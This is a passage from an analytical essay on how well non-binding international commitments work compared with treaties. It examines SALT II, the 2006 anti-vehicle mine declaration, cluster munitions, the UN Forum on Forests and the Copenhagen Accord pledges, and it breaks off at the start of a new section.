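| Launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, on land and at sea: 1,200 | about 1,050 | about 750 |
| Launchers for multiple-warhead missiles on land: 820 | 550 | about 600 |

The two governments exchanged the figures in the first row when they signed. The other figures come from a secret order of May 1986, which the State Department has since published as *National Security Decision Directive 227*. Reagan complained in the order that the treaty had codified build-ups instead of reductions. By his account, Soviet forces had since grown to within a few launchers of both lower ceilings, and the warheads on Soviet ballistic missiles had risen from about 7,000 to more than 9,000.

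Reagan took this as proof that the ceilings were too generous. But a force that grows quickly and stops just short of two separate ceilings may well have stopped because of them. Or Soviet negotiators may have asked for ceilings that fitted their existing plans. Only Soviet planning papers from before 1979 could settle the question.

The overall ceiling required the Soviet Union to remove about 250 launchers. The United States had to remove only about 30, most of which could be old bombers in storage. In June 1985, in *National Security Decision Directive 173*, Reagan listed the total number of Soviet launchers among the concerns Moscow had not resolved. His government therefore doubted that the Soviet Union had made the one clear reduction the treaty required of it.

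### What the United States dismantled

The United States did not reach any of the treaty's ceilings until 1985, so The New Republic's *Why to Comply* argued that the treaty had not limited either side at all. That year the United States had 1,190 multiple-warhead missiles: 550 on land, 16 on each of 31 Poseidon submarines, and 24 on each of six newer Trident submarines. A seventh Trident submarine was about to bring the total to 1,214, over the ceiling of 1,200. Reagan ordered the Navy to take one Poseidon submarine, the USS Sam Rayburn, out of service, which brought the total to 1,198.

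This was a real but small concession. The Navy kept the hull and converted it, as Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, noted in his *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The vessel later served as a training ship for reactor crews.

When the eighth Trident submarine was ready in May 1986, Reagan ordered the Navy to retire two more Poseidons. He wrote that the Navy had long planned to scrap both when their reactor fuel ran out, and that he would have refuelled them if they had been worth the money. The United States therefore stayed within the limits without giving up anything it wanted to keep.

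In the same order, Reagan ended the policy of observing the treaty. The treaty also set a combined ceiling of 1,320 on multiple-warhead missiles and bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles. After the two Poseidons retired, there were 1,190 such missiles, which left room for 130 bombers. The United States first broke the limits that November, when the Air Force equipped the 131st. Reagan could have stayed within them by scrapping more old submarines. The Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy* pointed out that he could do so on the grounds that they, too, were uneconomic. In that case, outsiders could not have told whether he was complying with the treaty or saving money.

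The best evidence that the limits had shaped American forces is Reagan's order. In it, he wrote that military planning would need more time "to move out from under the shadow of previous assumptions", apparently meaning the assumption that the United States would stay within the limits.

### The compliance dispute

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that both countries honoured SALT II until 1986, but Reagan said the Soviet Union had violated it. His main charge concerned the SS-25, a mobile missile. The treaty allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, and his administration counted the SS-25 as a second. Moscow said it was a permitted update of an older missile. Reagan also accused the Soviet Union of encrypting the data its missiles sent back during tests, which the treaty prohibited when the encryption hindered verification. The two governments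 argued over these charges in a joint commission that had no power to decide them.

Reciprocity worked best for what each side could count, and less well for clauses that needed interpretation. Both governments could see silos and submarines by satellite, and both had reason to expect that a breach would bring a response. In a later order, *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan gave Soviet violations as the main reason for ending American observance. That may be true, but he had disliked the treaty from the start, and by its own terms it would have expired in December 1985.

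Ratification might not have prevented the dispute. The violations Reagan listed included a large radar in Siberia that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which both countries had ratified. The Soviet government admitted this breach in 1989.

Reagan replaced the SALT II ceilings with a looser promise that the United States would not deploy more launchers, or more warheads on ballistic missiles, than the Soviet Union. Neither country began an unlimited build-up, but budget limits and the talks on deeper cuts, which produced a binding treaty in 1991, may explain that just as well as the habit of observing the ceilings does.

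### The 2006 declaration on anti-vehicle mines

Anti-vehicle mines lie under roads and fields until something heavy drives over them. They can stay live for decades, and those made mostly of plastic are very hard to find. The HALO Trust, a mine clearance group, estimated that Somaliland could have been free of mines by 2012, and donors could have saved about $30 million, if the mines on its roads had had metal cases (Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, *Report of the informal meeting on Mines other Than Anti-Personnel Mines*, 2016).

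In 2001 seven states, including the United States, proposed a CCW protocol requiring anti-vehicle mines to be detectable and to have a limited life. Five years of expert meetings followed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anti-Vehicle Mines Proposal Falters*, China and Russia led the opposition in 2005, and the supporters could have forced a vote, but CCW members discourage this. At the review conference of November 2006, Pakistan's delegate denied that clearance teams needed mines to be detectable, and the conference adopted nothing on the subject.

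On 16 November eleven governments issued their own text, the United Nations' *Declaración sobre las minas antivehículo* (2006) in its Spanish version. Each government stated that it intended to adopt these practices as national policy:

- Outside a marked area that guards or fences keep closed to civilians, it would use only mines that a common detector can find, meaning a signal equal to at least 8 grams of iron buried 5 centimetres deep.
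- Outside such an area, at least 90 percent of its mines would destroy or neutralise themselves within 45 days, and no more than one in a thousand would still work after 120 days.
- It would not transfer mines that failed these standards, except for destruction or for training and research in clearance. Nor would it transfer any to a state that had not declared the same policy.

By February 2007 the United Nations' *Declaration on Anti-Vehicle Mines* (2007) listed 25 states. The list did not include Finland, Germany, Japan or Poland, four of the seven states that had proposed a protocol in 2001.

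The declaration kept the rules that a Finnish coordinator had worked out during the treaty talks. This seems to fit Raustiala's argument that states will concede more on substance if the agreement is not binding, but no objector conceded anything. China, Russia and Pakistan did not sign, so the supporters had no need to soften the rules for them.

### Did the signatories change their practice?

For some signatories the declaration changed nothing, which looks like the selection effect. Belgium's delegate told the closing meeting that his country already followed the declaration's principles, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008). The United States had adopted a policy in February 2004 of largely giving up persistent anti-vehicle mines after 2010, according to the Heritage Foundation's summary. India's delegate also said his country's practice was consistent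 with the declaration, though India never joined it.

The American record after 2006 was at first consistent with the declaration. In November 2015 the American delegate told the meeting in Geneva that the United States used only detectable mines, that all its anti-vehicle mines could self-destruct and self-deactivate, and that it kept a few plastic mines for testing. He added that the United States would not transfer any mine its own forces would not use.

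The United States did not keep to its transfer rule when Ukraine needed mines. In September 2022 the Pentagon announced it would send artillery shells that scatter anti-tank mines. Crews can set these mines to destroy themselves after four or 48 hours, as ABC News' *The US is sending antipersonnel land mines to Ukraine* explains, so they meet the standard for active life. But Ukraine is not on the list of states that declared the same policy. Then in 2023 the United States sent thousands of M21 mines, according to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2023). The M21 is a heavy steel mine, so it is easy to detect, but its mechanical fuse has no timer and it stays live until someone clears it. A press article preserved by News Sniffer cites a government audit that counted more than 178,000 M21s in American stocks in 2002.

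The M21 shipments went against both the rule on standards and the rule on recipients. No government could claim a legal breach, since the declaration recorded only what its signatories intended. It had no reporting requirement and no procedure for leaving, so Washington did not have to explain itself or withdraw. Some of the American commitment may have lapsed earlier, when the Department of Defense stopped distinguishing anti-vehicle from antipersonnel mines in its 2020 policy, on the grounds that every mine in its "operational inventory" had safety features.

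Researchers counted 137 incidents involving these mines in the first nine months of 2015, which killed 232 people and injured 259. Syria, Mali, Ukraine, Cambodia, Afghanistan and Yemen had the most incidents, and none of them had signed the declaration. Many of the mines were decades old or had been laid by armed groups. As with the pledges on anti-satellite tests, most of the states that joined were not the ones whose conduct mattered.

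The declaration did not lead to a binding instrument either. CCW members held another meeting of experts in 2012 and could not agree on any further work. The campaign group Article 36's *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012) found them divided over the same points as before, and also criticised the old proposals as too weak. It argued that a detection standard written for a minefield does little to help a team looking for one mine on ten kilometres of road.

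### Cluster munitions inside and outside the CCW

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets, some of which fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. The 2006 conference also deadlocked on these weapons. Campaigners said at the closing meeting that 27 countries wanted talks on a binding instrument, but the conference agreed only to more discussion. Norway then invited willing states to Oslo to negotiate outside the CCW.

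The American delegate objected that only the CCW brought producers and users of cluster munitions together with governments that wanted to restrict them. Britain's delegate, who had wanted to ban only "dumb" cluster munitions, also regretted that some states had given up on the CCW before the discussions ended. Eighteen months later, in Dublin, Britain accepted a convention that banned almost every type, and it withdrew its remaining stocks from service. The separate talks therefore seem to have led at least one important military power to accept more than it had intended.

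The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons. Its parties have destroyed more than a million of them, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross. Destroying them was a much clearer sacrifice than anything SALT II or the mine declaration required.

CCW members kept negotiating, and in 2011 the United States backed a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones, at least for a time. Because the CCW decides by consensus, about fifty states were able to block it. Many of them had already renounced the weapon entirely and thought a weaker treaty would make its use respectable again.

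### The American policy of 2008

In July 2008, weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon announced that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. The timing suggests that the new convention prompted the policy, though Congress had already barred exports of less reliable types at the end of 2007.

The Pentagon dropped the policy in November 2017, a year before the deadline, because it had not obtained enough replacements and wanted to keep its stocks for a large war. The policy therefore ended just before it would have required the armed forces to give up something they valued. It may have encouraged restraint in the meantime. American forces fired large numbers of cluster munitions in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but in the next twenty years they made only one confirmed attack with them, in Yemen in 2009.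 They fought few enemies in that period against whom the weapon would have been very useful, however, so the policy may explain little of the decline.

In July 2023, when Ukraine was short of ordinary shells, President Biden agreed to send cluster munitions. The Pentagon put their failure rate at up to 2.35 percent, more than twice the limit in its abandoned policy. The 2007 export law still applied and forced Biden to make a formal exception through a presidential waiver, which that policy could not do. But the law didn't stop the shipments, and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2025) records that the United States had announced at least seven transfers by October 2024.

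### Leaving a treaty before a war

The war in Ukraine also weakened binding treaties. Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the government gave notice that September, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The ICRC noted that no state had previously left a global humanitarian treaty. Lithuania had been one of the first eleven states to back the 2006 mine declaration.

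Lithuania's defence minister told parliament that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would not use, according to Ukrinform's *Lithuania pulls from convention banning cluster munitions*. A Lithuanian politician quoted by Just Security expected that the United States "will probably help" his country acquire cluster munitions. The American transfers to Ukraine may thus have made it easier for a party to leave the convention, although fear of Russia is enough to explain Lithuania's withdrawal.

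The 1997 convention against antipersonnel mines lost more members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia. Ukraine, which is still a party, accepted American antipersonnel mines in November 2024 and announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. According to Landmine Monitor (2024), the American defence secretary said Ukraine was also making its own mines.

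The cluster munition convention has held up better. It had 112 parties in September 2025, according to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), and Lithuania is still the only state to have left. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) names Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users of the weapon. None had joined the convention.

As with Britain's bombing orders, the non-binding limits were easier to abandon than a treaty. The United States sent M21 mines to Ukraine without renouncing the 2006 declaration, whereas Lithuania had to withdraw publicly from its treaty, and at least 47 countries condemned the decision.

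The treaties' legal form may also have hastened the exit. Under Article 20 of the cluster munition convention, a party at war cannot withdraw until the war is over (Human Rights Watch, 2025), and the mine ban treaty has a similar rule. The drafters wanted to hold states to the ban when they would be most tempted to break it, but the rule also gives a government that expects an invasion good reason to leave while it is still at peace.

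## Forests: what observers inside the negotiations saw

The voluntary limits on bombs and mines failed when governments wanted the weapons, but they did not obviously stop anyone from agreeing to something stronger. Critics of forest diplomacy make a more serious charge, that governments opposed to a forest treaty set up a non-binding body so that demand for a treaty would fade. Documents alone can't prove this, because no government would write such an aim into a resolution. The best evidence comes from Radoslav Dimitrov, who sat in on the talks.

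### Why Rio produced no convention

The idea of a forest convention grew out of a review of an aid scheme, the Tropical Forests Action Plan. Ola Ullsten, a former Swedish prime minister who reviewed the plan, was appalled at how little it had done to restrict deforestation, according to India Environment Portal's *Forests of global contention*. He thought international law might succeed where aid had not. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) took up the idea, partly because another UN agency was running the talks on ozone and biodiversity. In 1990 the United States became the first state to propose a convention. The deadline was the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, officially the UN Conference on Environment and Development (UNCED).

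Many accounts blame the failure on sovereignty, because Malaysia and other developing countries would not let outsiders decide what they did with their trees. Two studies put more weight on money. De Campos Mello (1993), in *North-South Conflicts and Power Distribution in UNCED Negotiations*, explained how the apparently weaker side got its way by asking which side needed an agreement more. Tropical deforestation worried voters in rich countries, so their governments were the ones asking for change. Developing countries had nothing to gain in the short run from logging less unless someone compensated them.

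Davenport (2005), in *An Alternative Explanation for the Failure of the UNCED Forest Negotiations*, used interviews, documents and counterfactual scenarios. She concluded that the United States, which led the push for a convention, could have changed its opponents' minds but did not want a treaty enough to pay for it. If she is right, the convention had failed before states had a weaker text to use as an excuse for rejecting it.

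The summit adopted the United Nations' *Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles for a Global Consensus* (1992), usually called the Forest Principles. Its fifteen principles give each state the "sovereign and inalienable right to utilize, manage and develop" its forests, explicitly including the right to convert them to other uses. Under the principles, rich countries should provide "new and additional" money, and states should remove unilateral bans on timber imports that conflict with international agreements. The principles also call for national policies, impact assessments, protected areas and efforts "towards the greening of the world", but set no target or deadline for any of them.

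This case therefore does not support Raustiala's argument that states will accept stronger content in exchange for a weaker legal form. The opponents disliked the proposed convention's content as well as its legal force, and they kept both out of the final text. Campaigners at Rio called the result a "Chain-Saw Charter", according to a history of the summit cited in Saunders's *Moving on from Rio*. Even so, many developing countries worried that donors would treat the Principles as soft law and make aid and trade conditional on them. The preamble also contained a promise to keep the Principles under assessment, which left one opening for later talks.

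### From Rio to the UN Forum on Forests

In 1994, Canada, which wanted a treaty, and Malaysia, which had opposed one, sponsored an informal working group. The United Nations then ran two formal rounds of talks, the Intergovernmental Panel on Forests (IPF), which finished in 1997, and its successor, the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests (IFF). The two rounds produced some 270 "proposals for action". *The IPF and IFF Proposals for Action* (United Nations Forum on Forests, 2002) later sorted them by who was supposed to carry them out.

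The Intergovernmental Forum's last session, in New York in February 2000, had to decide what should follow it. By then countries no longer split neatly between North and South. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 February 2000* (2000) gives their positions a week before the deal. The European Union, Switzerland, Poland, Senegal, Zimbabwe and others supported a binding instrument. Malaysia wanted a permanent UN body that would eventually lead to one, and Canada proposed a negotiating committee alongside the new body. Brazil thought there was too little consensus or knowledge to begin negotiations. New Zealand argued that treaty talks would delay action in the forests. The United States, which had proposed a convention ten years earlier, asked for more emphasis on carrying out existing arrangements.

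The Indian magazine Down To Earth (2000) reported that Canada would not agree to a new body until there was progress toward a treaty. In October 2000, the UN's Economic and Social Council adopted a compromise resolution that created the UN Forum on Forests, open to every state, and told it to consider the treaty question "within five years".

### Dimitrov's account

Dimitrov watched twenty-one rounds of talks and interviewed forty-four diplomats and policymakers. His access matters because journalists and campaigners are shut out of much of the bargaining. In an interview on The Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021), he recalled how the Forum began. The United States and Brazil had led the coalition against a treaty. He was in the room when, with time running out, the American delegation proposed a permanent UN body for non-binding discussion.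 He said everyone else opposed the idea at first.

The delegations then negotiated the new body's mandate word by word. According to Dimitrov, they made sure that it could not write, carry out or fund forest policy. He calls the Forum an empty institution and argues that it also works as a decoy. In his view, campaigners would have kept pressing for a treaty if the talks had collapsed, but the Forum gave governments something to point to. He reads the Copenhagen Accord on climate change the same way.

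Dimitrov's earlier *Hostage to Norms* (2005) argued that governments felt bound by a norm that states should deal with environmental problems together. They created a hollow Forum because abandoning the deadlocked talks would have looked bad. Both explanations can be true, since the norm gives governments a reason to want a decoy. But a government that wants to avoid embarrassment is not necessarily trying to prevent a treaty.

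### How far the documents support him

According to the record of February 2000, the negotiating text came from the session's two co-chairs, who had proposed a UN Forest Council. The G-77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, preferred a forum that met every year. Dimitrov's account of who wanted the Forum may describe an earlier moment, but by the final week the idea had several sponsors, and some of them wanted a stronger body with its own fund.

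In the same record, the G-77 and China said that the forum should develop policy and coordinate its implementation "rather than" mobilise political support for a convention. This is close to the statement a critic would hope to find, because it shows that at least one large bloc openly wanted a body that would not campaign for a treaty.

The mandate is less empty than Dimitrov's summary suggests, because it let the Forum discuss policy, although not decide it. FAO (2001) reprinted the resolution, under which the Forum was to provide for "continued policy development and dialogue among Governments", monitor progress through national reports and help to mobilise money. But the mandate's verbs are weak (facilitate, promote, enhance), and the Forum had no power to adopt rules that members must follow. Developing countries also did not get the forest fund they had asked for.

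That limit may not show any special intent, because it is normal for a body that reports to the Economic and Social Council. The Forum took its working rules from the Council's existing commissions. Its members could vote, but the treaty's supporters never used that right to force a decision.

The five-year clause is harder to reconcile with the idea of a decoy, since a government hoping to bury the subject would not normally agree to a date for reopening it. But opponents kept the clause very cautious. Before negotiations could begin, the Forum was to consider recommending "the parameters of a mandate" for a legal framework to the Council, and through it to the General Assembly.

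An observer in the room can report who proposed a clause and who struck it out. Motives are harder to establish, and the people he interviews afterwards have their own reasons to blame someone else. A mandate can also look deliberately emptied when nobody planned it. For example, one delegation may remove the money, another may remove the power to set policy, and a third may accept what remains because the alternative is nothing. The treaty's supporters may not have been candid either. In February 2000 some delegates suspected that certain rich countries were dragging out the finance talks to hide how little extra money they had to offer, because revealing it might have lost a treaty the votes of poorer states.

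### The five-year review and the 2007 instrument

Pressure for a treaty did not fade soon after 2000, as it should have if the Forum was a decoy. IIED's *The Development of Global Forest Policy* found that negotiators kept returning to the treaty question through the panel, its successor and the new Forum. In 2004 the Forum adopted five resolutions but could not agree on one about coordinating policy, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–27 May 2005* (2005).

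The five-year review, held in New York in May 2005, went badly. ITTO, the organisation for trade in tropical timber, described ministers leaving feeling underused. At eight in the evening on the second-last day, the chair circulated a new draft that was entirely in brackets, and the session ended without a ministerial declaration. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Fifth Session of the United Nations Forum on Forests* (2005) reported that many of those involved conceded failure.

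That draft did contain provisional agreement on several goals, the first of which was to reverse the loss of forest cover worldwide. In 2006 the Forum endorsed four global objectives, beginning with the same aim. United Nations (2006) gave the Forum additional functions, such as linking forests to the wider development goals, and the governments put off the question of a treaty until 2015. In 2007 they adopted a "non-legally binding instrument on all types of forests" built around the four objectives. Text from the failed chair's draft thus passed into an adopted instrument within two years, but that instrument was also non-binding.

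An article from the publisher Tudor Rose calls the 2007 instrument the main output of state-led efforts at unified forest governance, and says the review had left members no closer to a forest law. In 2015, governments again decided against a treaty. They extended the arrangement to 2030 and renamed the text the "UN Forest Instrument", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–13 May 2022* (2022). The new title omits the words "non-legally binding", but the legal status stayed the same.

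Demand for a global treaty faded over about fifteen years, despite at least one serious attempt to revive it. The Forum probably contributed to this, because every review gave treaty supporters a reason to wait for the next one. By contrast, supporters of a cluster munitions ban left the CCW and wrote their own treaty in less than two years. Leaving was also much less attractive for supporters of a forest treaty, because a treaty without Brazil would have missed the largest tropical forest in the world.

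### The case against a treaty

Saunders, a Canadian lawyer writing in 1995, argued that the main forest problems were developmental rather than legal, and that progress should not have to wait for a binding agreement. He thought each agreement should be judged by what it contributed to sustainable forest use, and by that standard he found the informal talks after Rio useful.

Some campaigners went further and suspected that the treaty itself was the decoy. Tony Juniper of Friends of the Earth told Down To Earth that the European Union wanted "a piece of paper to show off" to its own public. A vague convention could have calmed voters at least as well as a vague Forum and would have been harder to criticise.

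Supporters of the voluntary route can point to three developments since Rio:

- National forest programmes. The UN talks gave governments a common outline for planning forest policy, and donors paid for some of the work in poorer countries. But the Tropical Forests Action Plan had already promoted national plans in the 1980s, with the results that appalled Ullsten.
- Criteria and indicators. Groups of countries agreed on what to measure when they judge whether a forest is in good condition, and some treaty opponents, including the United States, took part. ITTO published its criteria for tropical forests in March 1992, three months before Rio, so the Forest Principles can't take credit for starting this.
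- Private certification. The Forest Stewardship Council, which campaigners, timber buyers and others founded in 1993, lets companies label wood from forests that meet its standards. It covers around 160 million hectares, about 4 percent of the world's forest, and most of that is in Europe and North America, where deforestation was not the main problem.

The last of these may be partly due to the failure at Rio, since campaigners who had lost hope in governments turned to shops and sawmills instead. If so, the lack of a treaty changed conduct, though the Forest Principles did not.

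### What happened to the forests

The FAO collects national figures on forest area every five years. Its Global Forest Resources Assessment of 2025 gives the following annual averages, in millions of hectares:

| Period | Forest cleared | Net loss after regrowth and planting |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 17.6 | 10.7 |
| 2000–2015 | 13.6 | 3.7 |
| 2015–2025 | 10.9 | 4.1 |

The Forum's defenders can point out that countries now clear about 40 percent less forest each year than in the 1990s. Critics can answer that countries still clear nearly 11 million hectares a year, and that net loss has stopped falling because less new forest is growing. In 2017 the Forum's members adopted a target of expanding forest area by 3 percent, or roughly 120 million hectares, by 2030, but forest area has shrunk by about 40 million hectares since 2015.

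None of this shows what effect the Forum had. Planting in China accounts for much of the regrowth, and the Chinese government had its own reasons for it, such as floods and erosion. Brazil's space research institute found that clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,600 in 2012, rose to about 13,000 in 2021, and roughly halved by 2024. Brazil belonged to the Forum throughout, but how hard its government enforced its own law changed, as did the prices of beef and soy.

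IISD (2024), summarizing a 2024 expert review, credits international forest governance with some progress on deforestation rates. That may be right, but that governance includes climate finance, trade rules and certification as well as the Forum, and we can't separate their effects using deforestation rates alone. We also don't know what a treaty would have achieved. It might have halved forest loss, or Brazil and Indonesia might have stayed out, in which case very little would have changed.

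### Comparing talks that failed

Comparing failed talks with successful ones could help answer this question, but Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) complained in *International Nonregimes* that researchers had hardly tried. They define a nonregime as any policy area in which at least three countries have national policies but states have no multilateral agreement. They divide nonregimes into those where states never negotiated, such as coral reefs, those where talks stalled, such as forests, and those where governments gave up.

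They argue that researchers who study only successful treaties may mistake what those treaties have in common for causes. Networks of scientists, for instance, appear behind many environmental treaties, but scientists were just as active on coral reefs, where no treaty followed. Researchers would miss this if they left out the failures. The article counts forests as having no regime, but anyone who thinks a non-binding instrument can govern would have to count them differently. That leaves open whether such texts work, since the answer depends partly on how a regime is defined.

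### Europe tries without the opponents

The talks on a binding agreement for Europe's forests are a useful comparison. European forest ministers opened them in Oslo in June 2011. Neither the United States nor Brazil was a party, and no bloc of tropical countries was asking for compensation. The participants included the European Union, Russia, Norway and Switzerland, which had all favoured a stronger commitment in 2000.

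The talks still closed without a treaty in November 2013. Delegates had agreed on most of the text but left some points open, including whether the treaty should come under the United Nations. Ministers met in Madrid in 2015 and decided only to keep looking for common ground.

The failure of the treaty's European supporters to finish one among themselves weakens the claim that the Forum and its sponsors prevented a global forest treaty. But they tried a decade after the Forum began, when interest had perhaps already cooled, and Europe had its own voluntary guidelines dating from 1993, which made a treaty seem less urgent. A believer in the decoy theory could read the European failure as more evidence for it. That is a reason to be careful with the theory, since it is hard to test if it fits whether the European talks succeeded or failed.

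### The Global Pact for the Environment

The Global Pact began as a more ambitious proposal. In 2017 a group of mostly French-led jurists drafted a 26-article treaty that would have made general principles of environmental law binding, beginning with a right to a healthy environment. President Emmanuel Macron took it to the United Nations that September. In May 2018 the General Assembly voted 143 to 5 to set up a working group, with the United States and Russia among those against.

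The working group met three times in Nairobi in 2019. Many delegations doubted that environmental law had gaps that a new treaty could fill, and some feared that general principles would disrupt the specific treaties they already had. The group recommended a political declaration instead, which governments adopted in Nairobi in March 2022. The declaration reaffirmed existing commitments and did not provide for a binding pact.

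The right in the Pact's first article did better outside the Pact negotiations. In July 2022 the General Assembly recognised a human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment by 161 votes to none, with eight abstentions. That resolution is also non-binding, and the Pact was not its source. More than a hundred national constitutions already contained some version of the right, and the UN Human Rights Council had recognised it in October 2021, while the declaration was still under negotiation.

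## The Copenhagen Accord: pledges checked against emissions

The Forest Principles contained no targets to check. The climate summit in Copenhagen in December 2009 also ended without a treaty, but leaders wrote a political declaration, the Copenhagen Accord, that invited each government to set an emissions target for 2020. Because countries report their emissions, researchers could later compare these pledges with the results.

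### A text written in a day

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty that nearly every state has joined, sets no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries only, and the United States did not join. Kyoto's first limits ran until 2012, and two working groups had until the Copenhagen summit to draft what would follow.

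According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, states could not agree on a binding treaty at Copenhagen because their demands were incompatible. The United States insisted on legal commitments for developed and developing countries alike, while China refused any legal limit on its emissions. Countries that already had Kyoto targets would not take on new ones unless the United States and the large emerging economies joined a binding agreement.

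On 18 December, the last scheduled day of the conference, leaders and ministers from more than 25 countries drafted a short text themselves. Barack Obama settled the final points that evening with the leaders of Brazil, China, India and South Africa. The conference's Danish president then proposed that all the countries adopt the text as a decision. His draft, the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), is written in the name of all the heads of delegation present in Copenhagen.

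The Convention's members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus. Overnight Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela objected, some to the weakness of the text and several to the way a small group had written it. In the morning the delegates agreed only that the conference "takes note" of the Accord, wording that acknowledges a document without approving it. They also changed the opening, so the official UNFCCC record attributes the Accord to the heads of "the following delegations" and lists the countries. Other states could add their names by writing to the secretariat, and about 140 had associated themselves with the Accord by late 2010.

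Only 55 governments sent in their pledges by the deadline of 31 January 2010, and Cuba wrote to express its absolute opposition, according to Scientific American's *Majority of world's countries miss Copenhagen Accord deadline*. More countries pledged later. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, counted targets from 42 developed countries and planned actions from 45 developing ones, 15 of which included a figure for the whole economy (*Analysing the emission gap between pledged emission reductions*, 2012).

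### From Copenhagen to Cancun and Paris

A year later, in Cancun, the full conference adopted most of what it had only taken note of in Copenhagen. According to *COP 16 Cancun*, a summary by the American climate policy group C2ES, the Cancun decisions brought the Accord's essential elements into the UN Convention. Only Bolivia objected, and the Mexican chair ruled that one state could not block a consensus.

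Under the draft, the parties would merely take note of rich countries' targets, which were to appear in a separate document. The Bolivian delegate, Pablo Solón, complained that this document did not exist, according to Third World Network, a campaign group. He added that if it was going to contain the Copenhagen pledges, rich countries would cut their emissions by only 13 to 17 percent from 1990 levels, and the world would warm by 4 °C.

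| Element | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Cancun decisions, 2010 | Paris Agreement and decision, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Recognises "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C | Goal of holding warming below 2 °C | Aim of "well below 2 °C", with efforts toward 1.5 °C |
| National targets | Each government lists its own for 2020 | The conference takes note of those lists | Each government must submit a plan every five years, which it "intends to achieve" |
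| Finance | Rich countries will mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 | The same goal | Rich countries intend to continue to 2025, and a higher goal will follow |
| Reporting | Developing countries report every two years, with international consultation | A detailed system of reports and reviews | A binding duty to report, under rules that replace the Cancun system |

The Cancun decisions were still not a treaty. In Paris, governments made the procedures binding but not the targets. Under Article 4 of the Agreement, reproduced in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016), each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive national plans. A government breaks the treaty if it submits no plan, but not if it submits one, adopts policies "with the aim of achieving" it and still misses its target by a wide margin.

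American negotiators wanted emissions targets to stay non-binding, because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent. On the last day of the Paris conference, they found that the final draft said rich countries "shall" set targets for their whole economies. The French hosts changed the verb to "should" before the conference adopted the text.

Finance followed the same pattern. Article 9 obliges rich countries to provide it but gives no amount. The $100 billion figure appears only in the accompanying decision, as a floor for the next goal.

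The decision's preamble recalls the Cancun decisions but not the Accord, so tracing the wording back leads only to Cancun, although the content was a year older. Some of it was older still. The European Union had favoured a 2 °C limit since 1996, the 1992 Convention already required reports, and earlier in 2009 Australia had proposed that each country list its own commitments in a schedule. The leaders in Copenhagen added American and Chinese acceptance of one system that covered both countries.

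### Five pledges and their results

Kuramochi, den Elzen and colleagues (2020), in *Global emissions trends and G20 status and outlook*, a chapter of a UN report, assessed whether members of the G20, the group of the largest economies, were on course to meet their pledges under policies already in force. They then tested whether the pandemic would change the results, assuming that it cut a country's 2020 emissions by between 2 and 12 percent. Australia, Brazil, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and South Africa were on course without the pandemic. The United States was on course only when the pandemic's effect was included, and Canada, Mexico and South Korea were unlikely to meet their pledges even then.

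The measured results confirm those projections for the five cases below. The 2019 and 2020 figures are rounded from national inventories and, for China, from government announcements.

| Country | Pledge for 2020 | Result in 2019 | Result in 2020 | Met without the pandemic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17% below 2005 | 13% below | 21% below | Probably not |
| European Union | 20% below 1990 | A quarter below | Almost a third below | Yes |
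| China | CO₂ per unit of GDP 40–45% below 2005 | 48% below | 48% below | Yes |
| Canada | 17% below 2005 | Almost unchanged | 9% below | Missed anyway |
| South Korea | 30% below forecast, or about 543 million tonnes | 700 million tonnes | 656 million tonnes | Missed anyway |

Before the pandemic, American emissions were falling each year by slightly less than one percent of their 2005 level. At that pace they would have been about 14 percent below the 2005 level in 2020, short of the pledged 17 percent. The pandemic took them past the pledge in 2020, and in 2021 they rebounded to roughly the pledged level. The country reached that level without the emissions cap on which the pledge depended, which failed in the Senate in 2010. Kuramochi and colleagues attribute the decline to the shift from coal to gas and renewables. Cheap shale gas would have driven much of that shift whatever Obama had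 promised in Copenhagen.

China's pledge concerned carbon intensity, the CO₂ emitted for each unit of economic output. If an economy triples in size while its carbon intensity falls by 45 percent, it emits 65 percent more. China's economy more than tripled between 2005 and 2020. The government could therefore report that it had beaten its target years early, even though the country's greenhouse gas emissions rose to a record 14 billion tonnes in 2019, more than a quarter of the world's total.

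Canada had earlier accepted a binding target under Kyoto. Its emissions stayed far above that limit, and in December 2011 it gave notice that it was leaving the protocol. It then missed its non-binding Copenhagen pledge as well, so legal force made little visible difference to its conduct, though leaving Kyoto did require a formal step. South Korea set its Copenhagen target against a forecast of its future emissions. In 2016 its government replaced the 2020 figure in its domestic rules with a target for 2030, which required no international procedure.

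### Did the pledges change anything?

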